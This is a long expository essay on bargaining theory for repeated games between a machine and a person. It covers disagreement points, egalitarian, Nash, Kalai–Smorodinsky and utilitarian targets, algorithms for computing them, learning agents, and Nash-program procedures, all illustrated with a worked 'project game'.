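Diffractor proposes that each side's fallback should be its best response to the other's, and that the two should split the surplus over that fallback equally. The fallback is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player receives an instruction based on a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from it. In the prisoner's dilemma with an attack, this removes the threat because the second player does better by defecting than by attacking. The fallback is therefore (3, 3), and each side gets 4.

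Diffractor presents the proposal as a partial answer for two reasons. It leaves open which equilibrium to use when there are many, as in the project game. It is also unclear how to extend the proposal to larger groups, where the payoff a team can expect depends on whether everyone else is cooperating or fighting.

A comment on the post points out that the proposal gives players a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a designer builds the second player to value attacking a defector at 3.5 instead of 2. Attacking is then its best response, the fallback becomes (−3, 3.5), and the Nash target without payments is (2, 5). The designer gets 5 instead of 4 by building an agent that would want to carry out the threat. The commenter does not consider this a strong argument, since the scheme was never designed to make players report their preferences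 honestly. The incentive matters more when one party is a machine, because a designer chooses its values.

The comment also disputes the claim that threats lack credibility. An agent that chooses its policy in advance may do best by committing to go straight in Chicken if the talks fail, and can do so rationally because the other player would yield. This supports the prediction that threats work, but it does not make the resulting division fair.

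Another suggestion from the same discussion is to define disagreement as whatever actually happens when bargaining fails. This has some appeal in a repeated game, where the partners may see several breakdowns. But it rewards a player for harming the other side during a breakdown, because that lowers the other side's fallback in later negotiations. Players would then sometimes benefit from carrying out threats, which they never have to do under the coco value.

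A *no-interaction baseline* gives each side what it would have had if the other did not exist. The ability to harm the partner then has no value, because harm requires interaction. But a player still has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do alone, or to weaken the partner's alternatives before anyone measures them. It may also be impossible to give both players their baseline. Alone at the beach, the two hot-dog sellers would earn $100 and $200, but together they can earn at most $240, so they need some other fallback, such as competition at the beach. Treutlein notes more generally that the distinction between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome we take as the default.

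### When one side can punish or leave more easily

A machine and a person rarely have equal power. Suppose the machine controls files that the person also needs for other work, and could lock the person out without losing anything itself. If the machine takes this ability into account when setting the disagreement point, the targets in the project game move as follows.

| Loss the machine could impose on the person | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
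|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (15, 15) | (24, 12) | (27, 11) |
| 10 | (22.5, 12.5) | (27.5, 10.6) | (27, 11) |
| 20 | (29.2, 9.2) | (29.2, 9.2) | (31.8, 6.9) |

The Nash target stays at B for threats up to about 11.8 because B is a corner of the frontier these projects produce. On a smooth frontier, even a small threat would move it. The egalitarian target moves with any threat, however small.

A disagreement point records the players' payoffs but not how they would come to receive them. If the machine had an outside option worth 10 and no means of harming anyone, the egalitarian target would be (22.5, 12.5), the same as with a threat to impose a loss of 10. Kıbrıs reports the general criticism that bargaining theory gives two negotiations the same solution whenever their payoffs match, however much they differ in other respects. A designer who thinks that leaving is legitimate and harming is not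 has to apply that judgement when choosing the disagreement point, because the bargaining rules use only the payoffs.

A machine's ability to commit adds to the imbalance. It may run on fixed code that its partner can inspect, so its threat can be credible where a person's would not be. As the second player in the prisoner's dilemma with an attack, a machine could expect 4.75 from a threat, while a person in that position whose threat the machine did not believe would get 4.

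Superior information also counts as power under the coco value. In a second version of the hot-dog example, the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, with equal odds, and only the first seller knows the weather. Kalai and Kalai find a coco value of (115, 145). If neither seller knew the weather, the expected payoffs would match those of the original game and the value would be (95, 145), so the informed seller keeps all $20 that the knowledge adds. This is easier to defend than a reward for harm, because it leaves the other seller no worse off. But the theory covers only information that both sides can check afterward. It excludes private satisfactions, such as what someone gets from owning a work of art, and much of what a machine would need to know about a person's payoffs is of this kind.

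The target has to account for the person's power to leave, because they will leave if it gives them less than they can get elsewhere. But considering only their current alternatives would reward the machine for making them dependent. Suppose the person could earn 5 alone when the partnership began but has since lost that ability by relying on the machine. If the machine recalculates the Nash target from the current fallback, its own payoff rises from 22.5 to 27 and the person's falls from 12.5 to 11. The machine can avoid profiting from this by keeping the original disagreement point for dividing the gains and using the person's current alternatives only as a floor. The person then still gets 12.5, and the machine has to offer more only if their alternatives exceed that.

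## Computing each target and turning it into a sequence of play

After choosing a rule and a disagreement point, a machine must compute the target and turn it into a schedule that the two players can follow. In a game given as a payoff table, this takes a little arithmetic. In a game with states, where one round consists of many steps, the target is much harder to compute under some rules than others.

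### Finding the target in a payoff table

The project game has 16 joint actions, because each side has four choices. The utilitarian target is the easiest to find. The machine adds the two payoffs in each cell of the table and takes the largest total, which is at A. This calculation requires no disagreement point or mixing.

The egalitarian target may lie between two cells of the payoff table. Tossou and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most two joint actions always reaches it. The target lies on the outer boundary of the payoff region, which is made of straight edges between corners, and each corner is a cell of the table. The machine can therefore find the best mixture for each pair of joint actions and keep the one in which the smaller of the two players' gains is largest.

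Take two joint actions, a and b, and let w be the share of rounds for a. The two players' average gains are equal when

w = (g₂(b) − g₁(b)) / [(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) + (g₂(b) − g₂(a))].

The formula applies when the machine gains more than the person at one of the two joint actions and less at the other. For B and C it gives w = (20 − 0) / [(27 − 0) + (20 − 11)] = 20/36 = 5/9, and each side gains 15 on average. For A and C it gives w = 1/3 and an average gain of 13.3. For A and B no mixture equalises the gains, because the machine gains more at both. The best choice from this pair is B alone, where the smaller gain is 11. No other pair gives more than 15.

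This search compares only the smaller gains, so a machine that wants the leximin version also has to break ties by the larger gain.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can use the same formula, but the machine first has to solve two more problems to find the ideal gains. In the project game, these are the gains of 40 at A and 20 at C. Dividing by them turns B into (0.675, 0.55) and C into (0, 1), so B's share is 1 / (0.675 + 0.45) = 8/9. When the person has an outside option of 5, the machine's ideal gain of 34.1 comes from a mixture of A and B, so finding the ideal gains may need its own search over pairs.

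For the Nash rule, the machine maximises a product along each edge. If the two players' gains move in opposite directions between a and b, the product of the average gains is a quadratic in w with its peak at

w = −½ × [g₁(b) / (g₁(a) − g₁(b)) + g₂(b) / (g₂(a) − g₂(b))].

When the peak is above 1 or below 0, the best mixture on that edge is the nearer end. On both frontier edges of the project game, that end is B, as already calculated. The machine does not have to find the frontier pairs first, because pairs inside the region have smaller products. Mixing A and C gives at most 20 × 10 = 200, compared with 297 at B. But the machine must discard outcomes that are worse than disagreement for both players, because two negative gains have a positive product. A cell where each player loses 20 relative to disagreement would have a product of 400 and beat B.

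### From shares to rounds

The egalitarian target takes five rounds of B and four of C, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky target takes eight rounds of B and one of C. The Nash target uses only B, and the utilitarian target uses only A.

The players can carry out a mixture by choosing a project at random in each round, with probability 5/9 for B. Both need to see the same random signal. If each drew separately, they would name different projects in about half of the rounds and earn nothing in those.

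The players don't need a signal if they follow a fixed order. In the learning algorithm of Tossou and colleagues, they choose the joint action that they have played less often than its intended share. Both have seen the same history, so they make the same choice without communicating. For the egalitarian shares the order is B, C, B, C, B, C, B, C, B. After nine rounds each side has earned 135, and neither has been ahead by more than 16 at any point. If the pair played all five rounds of B first, the machine would be 80 ahead before the first round of C. With the random signal, the gap after nine rounds would have a standard deviation of about 54.

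For the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares, the same rule puts C in the second round and B in all the others. The person's average is 15.5 after two rounds and falls to 12 by the ninth, while the machine's rises from 13.5 to 24. If the partnership ends early, the machine falls short of its target. Leaving C until the ninth round would shift that risk to the person.

### When the cycle may never finish

The targets are long-run averages, but many partnerships are short. Suppose the pair has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so that it expects to play ten rounds but has only a 43 per cent chance of reaching the ninth. If the pair plays its five rounds of B first, the expected total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds is about 18.0 for the machine and 14.0 for the person. The alternating order removes nearly all of this inequality, giving 15.1 and 15.0.

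When both sides know how many rounds they will play, the machine can look for the best schedule of that length. Under the egalitarian rule, the best schedule maximizes the lower of the two players' average payoffs.

| Rounds | Best egalitarian schedule | Average payoffs (machine, person) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | (27, 11) |
| 2 | B once, C once | (13.5, 15.5) |
| 3 | B twice, C once | (18, 14) |
| 5 | B three times, C twice | (16.2, 14.6) |
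| 9 | B five times, C four times | (15, 15) |

The rules differ less in short games. If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximizes the smaller fraction of the ideal gains, it selects B in every round when a partnership lasts five rounds or fewer, as the Nash rule does. A round of C becomes worthwhile only when there are six or more rounds.

A known last round causes no further trouble here, because naming the same project is stable even in a single round. It would cause trouble in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round. The threat of losing future cooperation then can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

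Exact shares can also require very long cycles. With an outside option of 5 for the person, the Kalai–Smorodinsky target needs 125 rounds of B and 49 of C, 174 in all. Five rounds of B and two of C give average payoffs of (19.3, 13.6) instead of (19.4, 13.5). The machine's estimate of the person's payoffs will almost certainly be off by more than that, so the machine should propose the seven-round cycle.

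### FolkEgal, a search for games with states

In many joint tasks, the players' actions change the situation they face next. A *stochastic game* models this with a set of states, payoffs that depend on the state, and rules for how joint actions lead from one state to another. In the version Munoz de Cote and Littman study, each round is one whole game from start to finish, and rounds repeat indefinitely. A payoff table would need a row for every complete plan, and there are far too many plans to list.

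Their algorithm, FolkEgal, avoids the table by solving a series of planning problems in which a single decision-maker controls both players and maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. The weights change from one problem to the next, and standard methods solve each problem efficiently. On the project game, the algorithm would run as follows.

1. Find the two security values and the attack strategies, and measure all payoffs as gains. Here the security values are both 0.
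2. Find the best outcome for each player alone, which is A for the machine and C for the person. The machine gains more at A and the person gains more at C, so the equal-gain point lies somewhere between them.
3. Choose weights that make A and C equally good. With 1/3 on the machine's payoff and 2/3 on the person's, both score 13.3. The planning problem with these weights has a better solution, B, which scores 16.3.
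4. The machine gains more at B, so B replaces A. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 make B and C equally good, with a score of 15. No outcome scores higher, so the line between B and C is part of the frontier.
5. Alternate between B and C so that the gains are equal, and use the attack strategies as threats against a player who departs.

In a real stochastic game, each of these outcomes would be a complete joint plan for a round. The region that could still contain a better point is a triangle, and each pass of the search at least halves its area, so the number of passes grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. With payoffs up to 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, the paper's bound is 21 passes. If the smaller of the two players' gains at the end is no larger than the tolerance, the algorithm treats the game as pure competition and has both players defend themselves.

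Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small grid games in which two players move towards goals worth 100 points, lose points for each step and can block each other. They compared it with CE-VI, a method that computes a correlated equilibrium at every state. In one game, where the players start from unequal positions, CE-VI found a plan with payoffs of (32.1, 42.1), while FolkEgal's solution gives each player 37.2. FolkEgal uses the same plan in about nine rounds out of ten. In the remaining rounds, the second player steps aside so that the first can reach a nearby goal, which gives payoffs of (85, −10). Equal payoffs therefore depend on the second player accepting a loss about once in ten rounds, expecting the usual plan to resume.

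FolkEgal also did better in three of the other games and tied in the fourth. In a grid version of Chicken, it gave each player 83.6, while CE-VI gave one player 88.3 and the other 43.7. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 88.8 with FolkEgal and 46.5 with CE-VI.

These results support the search method more than they support the egalitarian rule. With both security values at 0, the Nash target in the asymmetric game is about (37.4, 36.9). This is nearly the same as the egalitarian target because, on this stretch of the frontier, one player loses almost exactly what the other gains. The utilitarian target would be at (85, −10) or beyond. The total at (85, −10) is 75, compared with 74.3 at the Nash target, but the second player gets less than its security value.

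How much planning the algorithm has to do depends on the rule. The utilitarian target requires solving one planning problem with equal weights. The Kalai–Smorodinsky target requires two extra searches to find the ideal gains, then the same search on rescaled payoffs.

The Nash target is harder to plan for, because planning methods usually rely on a *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a plan into the payoff now and the value of everything that follows. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that welfare functions other than the sum, such as the Nash product, have no such equation. Alternating between A and C shows why. The average payoffs are 20 and 10, with a product of 200, but the product in every round is 0. An agent that added up the products round by round would value this schedule at 0.

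The smaller gain has the same problem, as the example of the two professors showed. FolkEgal avoids it by solving only weighted sums and applying the egalitarian rule to the results.

### Computing every achievable outcome first

Another approach is to compute all the payoffs that the players could sustain and choose among them at the end. *Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell, 2009) gives an algorithm of this kind. Ordinary planning stores one number for each state, the best value the agent can get from there, while this algorithm stores the set of all payoff combinations that the players can reach in equilibrium from there.

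The algorithm starts with a set of payoffs for each state that is deliberately too large, then shrinks these sets repeatedly. For each joint action, it combines the sets of the states that might come next, weights them by their probabilities, discounts them and adds the immediate payoffs. It then merges the results across joint actions and removes every mixture that a player would want to abandon, given the threatened punishment. It stops when no set shrinks by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.9, no player could gain more than 0.2 by departing from the solution, and no exact equilibrium is better for everyone.

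The designer supplies the type of equilibrium, the threat and the bargaining solution. An earlier exact method by Murray and Gordon used the Nash solution, but Mac Dermed and Isbell leave the choice open. Because their algorithm applies the bargaining solution last, a designer can compare several solutions without repeating the computationally intensive part.

In their example, the Breakup Game, two players take turns to pass or to end the game. If the first player ends it, the payoffs are (1, −2), and if the second does, they are (2, −1). Each step of delay reduces later payoffs by a tenth. At the first player's turn, the sustainable payoffs form a triangle with corners (1, −2), (1, −0.5) and (1.8, −0.9). The security values are 1 and −2, since the first player can end the game immediately.

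With these values as the disagreement point, the egalitarian, Nash and utilitarian rules all select (1.8, −0.9), so the first player passes and the second ends the game on its first turn. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects about (1.63, −0.82), which is slightly better for the second player. The second player loses at both points, but less than the first player could force it to lose.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of states, but much faster with the number of joint actions. Mac Dermed and Isbell report that the method is practical only up to about 15 joint actions, which rules out more than four players. The project game, with 16 joint actions, is at that limit.

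### Which targets existing agents pursue

Designers of agents for repeated games have chosen different targets, usually giving the reason in a sentence or two. Some do not argue for any target. Littman and Stone presented their procedure only as an efficient way to find an equilibrium. Rob Powers, Yoav Shoham and Thuc Vu's criterion, which Tossou and colleagues strengthened, does not single out a target.

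Stimpson and Goodrich choose a target in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*. They argue that two copies of a smart algorithm should not settle for the one-shot equilibrium when cooperation is better for both. In their game, each agent divides units of a resource between a private goal and a group goal. Contributing to the group goal benefits everyone, but the contributor loses more than they get back. Each agent gets 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything.

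Each of their agents has an aspiration level and repeats its last action if the payoff met that level. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The aspiration then moves slightly towards the payoff the agent received. If aspirations start high and fall slowly, the first outcome that satisfies both agents is usually full cooperation, which they reach without computing the target. An agent needs to know only its own payoffs, but the method scales poorly, and with ten agents the average reward was falling towards 0.5.

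Lerer and Peysakhovich, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent called amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat). In training, it learns one policy that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs and another that is selfish. During play, it starts with the cooperative policy and adds up what its partner has gained by departing from that policy. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

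In Clifton and Riché's *welfare-optimal learning equilibrium*, nobody who deploys a learning agent could do better by deploying a different learning algorithm, and the agents' payoffs maximise some agreed measure of total welfare. The agents learn to maximise that measure together and check whether their partner is doing the same. If the partner defects, they punish it for a limited time and then return to cooperation.

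| Agent or algorithm | Target | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Munoz de Cote and Littman | Egalitarian | Fairest efficient solution |
| Tossou and colleagues | Egalitarian, with leximin tie-break | Links to fairness and to Rawls, monotonicity, uniqueness |
| Stimpson and Goodrich | Nash | Nash's definition of a fair bargain |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | Utilitarian | Natural in symmetric games |
| Clifton and Riché | Any welfare function; utilitarian in the experiments | Simplicity; the choice is an ethical one for the people deploying the agents |

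None of these agents aims for the Kalai–Smorodinsky target. Tossou and colleagues leave open whether agents that start without knowing the payoffs could learn that target or the Nash target as well as they learn the egalitarian one. The expert algorithms S++ and S#, which researchers have tested with people, have no single target.

The experiments by Stimpson and Goodrich, Lerer and Peysakhovich, and Clifton and Riché provide little evidence about which rule is best, because they used symmetric games, where the rules agree. In these games, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all select the frontier point with equal gains. The utilitarian rule also accepts this point, because if an outcome (a, b) has the largest total, so does its mirror image (b, a), and alternating between them gives equal payoffs with the same total. An agent that maximises the sum in a symmetric prisoner's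 dilemma could therefore be following any of the four rules.

The project game is not symmetric, and the utilitarian agents would have trouble with it. An amTFT agent would name A in every round. If the person refused, the agent would calculate that the person had gained nothing by refusing, since the person gets 0 under A too. It would therefore never register a defection and would keep naming A while both sides earned 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich did not design amTFT for this case, since they define a social dilemma as a game in which somebody can profit by departing from cooperation. The guarantee that Clifton and Riché prove does not cover it either, because it requires the punishment to leave each player strictly worse off than cooperation does, and the person gets 0 both ways.

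Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that people also care about how payoffs are distributed, and they suggest replacing the sum of payoffs with another objective during training. But the Nash product has no Bellman equation, so many standard learning methods cannot maximise it. Clifton and Riché expect that researchers may need to develop new ones.

Agents also have to recognise whether a partner is keeping to the schedule. Clifton and Riché run a statistical test on the partner's recent actions. In one of their games, players collect coins on a grid, and several routes to a coin are equally good. A partner who took an unexpected route would look like a defector, so they had to adjust the training to prevent this. amTFT avoids the problem by counting what the partner gained instead of comparing actions.

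This difference matters for a person following a nine-round cycle, who might lose track and name C when B is due, getting 0 instead of 11. The slip could count as a defection and lead to punishment under a test based on actions, but not under one based on gains, because the player gained nothing from it. The round is lost under either test, which cannot happen this way if the plan is to name B every time.

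## Which target would self-interested partners arrive at

A person can refuse the machine's proposal, whatever axioms it satisfies, then name a different project and wait for the machine to give way. If they expect to do better by holding out, both sides get zero payoff for several rounds, however fair the target is. A designer therefore has reason to ask which target two partners would reach if each wanted only the highest payoff for itself.

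Economists study this question by modelling a bargaining procedure as a game, with rules about who can propose what and when, and finding its equilibria. Nash began the search for procedures whose equilibria match the axiomatic rules, now called the *Nash program*. All four rules now have procedures or arguments of this kind, but some assume much more than others.

### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known procedure in 1982. In the project game, the machine and the person would take turns proposing a schedule of projects. If the other side accepts, the schedule runs forever. If the other side rejects it, that side makes the next proposal after a delay, during which both earn nothing. Both know all the payoffs, and a payoff that arrives one delay later counts δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1.

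In equilibrium, each side offers the other exactly what the other could get by waiting to make its own offer. Suppose the machine would propose the frontier point (x₁, y₁) and the person would propose (x₂, y₂). The person is just willing to accept if y₁ = δy₂, and the machine is just willing to accept if x₂ = δx₁. Therefore

x₁ × y₁ = x₁ × δy₂ = δx₁ × y₂ = x₂ × y₂.

The two proposals have the same product of gains. Along the frontier this product rises to a single peak and then falls, so the proposals lie on opposite sides of the peak. As delays get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the two proposals move together. They can only meet at the peak, which is the Nash target.

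| δ | Machine's proposal | Person's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (31.3, 7.4) | (15.6, 14.8) |
| 0.9 | (27.5, 10.6) | (24.8, 11.7) |
| 0.99 | (27.04, 10.97) | (26.77, 11.08) |

The first proposer has an advantage, because the other side accepts immediately, but the advantage disappears as δ approaches 1. The result depends on each side expecting the other to carry out only threats that would be in its interest when the time came. Without this condition, a player could threaten to reject anything below an arbitrary amount, and every division would be an equilibrium.

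Neither player in this game cares about fairness or the product of their gains, and the rules mention neither, so the procedure is evidence about what self-interest leads to. But it assumes that the partners bargain once, in a strict order of turns, and that the agreement then binds them forever.

### The pressure to settle

Partners may settle because they are impatient or because they fear the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, built an alternating-offers model for each motive. Both models lead to the Nash solution as the delay or the risk of collapse between offers becomes negligible, provided the utilities reflect the motive and the disagreement point fits the situation.

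If the person has other work worth 5 per round and can do it while the talks continue, the disagreement point is (0, 5) and the target is (22.5, 12.5), as calculated earlier. The target is the same if a random event could end the talks and leave the person with only that work.

If the person can take the other work only by leaving for good, and impatience is the two sides' only reason to settle, the target stays at B. The person would not give up 11 at B for 5 from the other work, so the machine can ignore the threat to leave. If the other work were worth 12, the person's payoff would rise to exactly 12. To predict its partner's behavior, a machine therefore has to know both how large the outside payoff is and how the person would get it.

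Unequal patience also moves the target. If the machine discounts at rate r₁ and the person at rate r₂, the same steps show that g₁^(r₂) · g₂^(r₁) has the same value at both proposals. The limit is therefore a weighted Nash solution in which each side's weight is the other side's discount rate.

In the project game, B remains the target as long as the person's interest rate is between about 0.8 and 2.1 times the machine's. If the person is four times as impatient as the machine, the target is (32, 6.8). If the machine is twice as impatient as the person, the target is (20, 13.3).

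A machine has no rent to pay, and its designer can make it as patient as they like. Under Rubinstein's rules, a patient enough machine could get almost all of what A offers. That prediction is sound, but the person has no reason to regard the split as fair.

A further difficulty is that the partners bargain during their relationship. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that Rubinstein's approach leaves out any relationship between them apart from the bargain itself. In a repeated game, the partners keep earning payoffs while they negotiate, and these payoffs depend on what they do. If both expect to follow some schedule on the frontier until they agree on another, the partner who would lose from a change has no reason to accept it.

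### Reputation and contracts

A later result accounts for payoffs during bargaining and is the argument for the Nash solution that comes closest to the repeated game. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies two players who each choose an action and a demand in every round. At any time, either player can accept the other's demand, and an enforceable contract then fixes both payoffs for the rest of the game.

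Each player also has a small chance of being stubborn, which means following a fixed plan regardless of payoff. Stubborn players announce their plans at the start. An ordinary player can imitate a stubborn one by announcing and following one of the same plans. If the players' demands conflict, each waits for the other to give way.

In the project game, suppose the machine demands B in every round and the person demands equal gains. An ordinary machine would get 15 by giving way and 27 by winning, so it will keep waiting only if the person gives way at a rate of at least 15/(27 − 15) = 1.25 times the interest rate. The person would get 11 by giving way and 15 by winning, so they will keep waiting only if the machine gives way at a rate of at least 11/(15 − 11) = 2.75 times the interest rate.

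Ordinary machines therefore give way faster than ordinary people in this standoff, so a machine that holds out looks stubborn sooner than a person who does the same. For the standoff to balance, an ordinary person must be likely to give way at the very start. As the initial chances that each side is stubborn shrink towards zero together, the probability that the person gives way immediately approaches 1.

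The same comparison favours the machine's demand for 27 over any demand by the person for more than 11, and the person's demand for 11 over any demand by the machine for more than 27. Each side can thus secure nearly its Nash payoff by refusing less. When the players can hurt each other during the standoff, the target is the Nash solution with threats the players choose.

The result needs several assumptions:

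- the players can sign enforceable contracts;
- they have the same interest rate and know each other's payoffs;
- stubborn players announce their plans truthfully, and some of them follow the plan that demands the Nash payoff and carries out the Nash threat.

A person working with a machine usually cannot sign a contract that fixes how the two will play for years. Abreu and Pearce note that without contracts, two players who both reveal that they are ordinary rather than stubborn return to the original repeated game, with all of its equilibria. Contracts alone do not select a single outcome either, because without stubborn types the players could still agree on any efficient outcome that gives each at least its security value.

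Contracts matter even in the project game, where neither side gains within a round by naming a different project from its partner. Suppose the pair settles on B and the person later starts naming C. If the machine gives in and accepts equal gains after five rounds without a match, the person loses 55 over those rounds and then gains an extra 4 per round, coming out ahead after fourteen rounds of equal gains. The machine could hold out for more rounds of A in the same way. An informal agreement on B lasts only if each side expects such attempts to fail.

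The assumption about announcements is just as important. In *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, Wolitzky (2011) keeps the contracts but lets some types of player look alike at first. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. If the only stubborn type defects and demands a payoff of 1 until it gets one, two ordinary players each receive 1.

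Wolitzky then adds a soft type, which behaves like the stubborn type at first but may accept a smaller offer at any moment. Suppose nine out of ten players with fixed plans are soft. An ordinary player who holds out then looks soft, so its partner waits for it to give way. By the time the partner gives up waiting, discounting has reduced the value of winning from 1 to 0.1, so imitating the stubborn type is no longer attractive. Either player's payoff could be anything between 0.1 and 1.9.

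The prediction changes with the kind of stubbornness the partner thinks likely, even if the chance that a player has a fixed plan is as small as before. A person used to software that gives in after a few refusals might expect a machine that holds out for B to give in too. The machine would then need a different way to show that its proposal is final.

### An auction for the Kalai–Smorodinsky target

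Moulin (1984), *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, gives a procedure for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the other rule that ignores payoff units. The players first compete for the right to make an offer by each naming a probability, and the player who names the higher one makes the offer. If the partner rejects it, a lottery gives the partner its favourite outcome with that probability, and otherwise both get nothing.

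Suppose both sides bid a chance of 50 per cent in the project game. If the machine wins the right to propose, the person could get 0.5 × 20 = 10 by rejecting, so the machine offers 10 and keeps 28.2. If the person wins, the machine could get 20 by rejecting, so the person offers 20. Both sides prefer to propose, so each would raise its bid slightly to win.

The bidding stops at 60 per cent because a higher bid would only reduce the winner's payoff. If the machine proposes, it has to offer the person 12, which leaves 24 for itself. The machine also gets 24 (0.6 × 40) if the person proposes, so it no longer matters who does. Both sides receive 60 per cent of their ideal gains, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky target.

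The calculation needs no exchange rate between the machine's payoffs and the person's, and neither player has to care about equal fractions. But ideal gains matter only because the rules let a player who rejects an offer try for its favourite outcome, and an ordinary partnership doesn't give the person this right. Somebody also has to run the lottery and make both sides accept the result. If the lottery led to A in every round, the person would get 0 and have no reason to keep working with the machine.

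*Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* describes a coin toss over who gets their favourite outcome as one of the simplest ways to settle a bargaining problem. The coin toss gives the same expected payoffs as taking turns between A and C. Both sides do better under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky target, so the coin toss does not decide between those two.

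### Why equal gains need a referee

Walter Bossert and Guofu Tan, and separately Youngsub Chun, proposed arbitration procedures for the egalitarian solution. In a much simpler procedure that shows what an arbitrator contributes, the machine and the person each write down a number without seeing the other's. The arbitrator takes the smaller number and chooses a schedule that gives each side exactly that gain. If no such schedule exists, both get nothing.

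Neither side can do better than writing 15. If the partner writes a smaller number, writing 15 does not change the result. If the partner writes a larger one, writing 15 secures a gain of 15, the largest equal gain the pair can reach, while a number above 15 leaves both with nothing. Selfish play therefore leads to the egalitarian target, but only because the arbitrator enforces equal gains.

This dependence on an arbitrator who compares payoffs is hard to avoid. Suppose a procedure's rules refer only to projects, rounds and probabilities. Doubling all the person's payoff numbers does not change their choices at any point, so the equilibria stay the same, but the egalitarian target moves from (15, 15) to (24, 12). A procedure that always reaches the egalitarian target must therefore have a unit for comparing payoffs built into its rules. The same argument applies to the ordinary utilitarian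 rule when the players' roles are fixed.

Money can provide the unit for measuring gains. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) trained an agent to sell a used car. The seller accepts no less than $12,500 and the buyer pays no more than $13,500, so they gain equally at $13,000. The agent estimates how much there is to share and calculates the egalitarian price. It then searches possible offers, with a language model suggesting moves, to steer the negotiation toward that price.

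The agent's training reward is the smaller of the two gains, negated if the agent gets less than its equal share, so the agent is trained to aim for the egalitarian solution. Shea and Yu prove that the expected result is the egalitarian solution if both sides can estimate the surplus without bias and the partner's own target satisfies symmetry, weak efficiency and strong monotonicity. But these three axioms already imply equal gains, as the proof of Kalai's theorem showed. Shea and Yu's result therefore assumes that the partner wants the egalitarian outcome, and is not evidence that a selfish partner would accept it.

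Their other theorem shows that the agent can guarantee an equilibrium by accepting the buyer's last offer or by giving up the entire surplus in its final turn. Since every division of the whole surplus is an equilibrium, reaching one does not imply that the price is fair.

### Agents that take both sides equally often

Self-interest can support the utilitarian solution without an arbitrator. In *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* (2023), de Jonge studies automated negotiators that choose from a finite list of offers. He models how far to concede as a game, and then has to choose among its equilibria. He argues for the one with the largest sum of payoffs because, if the agents take each side equally often, it gives each of them the highest expected payoff.

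In the project game with roles swapped, the two players would take turns having the machine's payoffs. The average payoff per round for each player would be:

| Rule applied in every round | In the machine's role | In the person's role | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash | 27 | 11 | 19 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Egalitarian | 15 | 15 | 15 |

These are the averages that Harsanyi's imagined chooser would calculate, but here the players receive them. Each player can compare 40 in one role with 20 in the other because both payoffs are its own. No comparison between people is needed, provided that both players value each role's outcomes the same way.

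The argument is less specific to the utilitarian rule than it appears from the table. If the players apply any of the other three rules to the whole relationship instead of each round, they also get 20 each, as in the earlier example with a fresh coin toss in every round. The gap between 20 and 15 is therefore the loss from insisting on equality in every round, as with the two professors who taught the same class forever.

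The agreement on A also depends on the roles being nearly balanced. A player who has the machine's role in a fraction q of rounds averages 40q from A and 27q + 11(1 − q) from B. This player prefers B if q is less than about 0.46, so even a slight imbalance breaks the agreement. Balanced roles may be realistic for two software agents that buy and sell equally often, but a person who works with a machine never takes the machine's place. If A helps the machine's owner and gives the person nothing, the person won't get the benefits in a later round.

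### Partners who learn from experience

When people start working together, they usually try something, see how their partner responds, and adjust. They rarely work out the equilibrium of a bargaining game first. Two accounts of learning agents suggest that this trial and error can lead to cooperation without leading to any one of the four targets.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* is a proposal from theoretical AI safety research. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how its partner behaves. A hypothesis may leave some of the partner's behavior open, in which case the agent plans for the worst behavior the hypothesis allows, which is what "infra-Bayesian" means here. Each hypothesis has a value, the payoff the agent can guarantee if the hypothesis is true.

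The agent acts on the most valuable hypothesis until the partner's behavior contradicts it. The machine might start by assuming the person will always work on A, and the person by assuming the machine will always work on C. Both hypotheses fail immediately. The agents then try less ambitious hypotheses, so their demands fall over time. Haggling can end once the region contains a point that satisfies both demands and each agent has a hypothesis that fits the other's behavior.

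Where the demands meet depends on how quickly each side lowers them. In the project game, they start at 40 and 20.

| How the demands fall | Where they meet |
|---|---|
| Both sides give up the same fraction of their ideal gain | (24, 12) |
| Both sides give up the same number of units | (29.2, 9.2) |
| The person gives up fractions three times as fast | (31.5, 7.2) |

Only the first row reaches one of the four targets, and its assumption about equal fractions already contains the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The agent's initial hypotheses and their weights determine the speed, so a designer can make the agent a tougher bargainer by giving it many ambitious hypotheses. If the agents favour simple hypotheses, they are more likely to settle on simple patterns, such as naming B every time rather than following a nine-round cycle.

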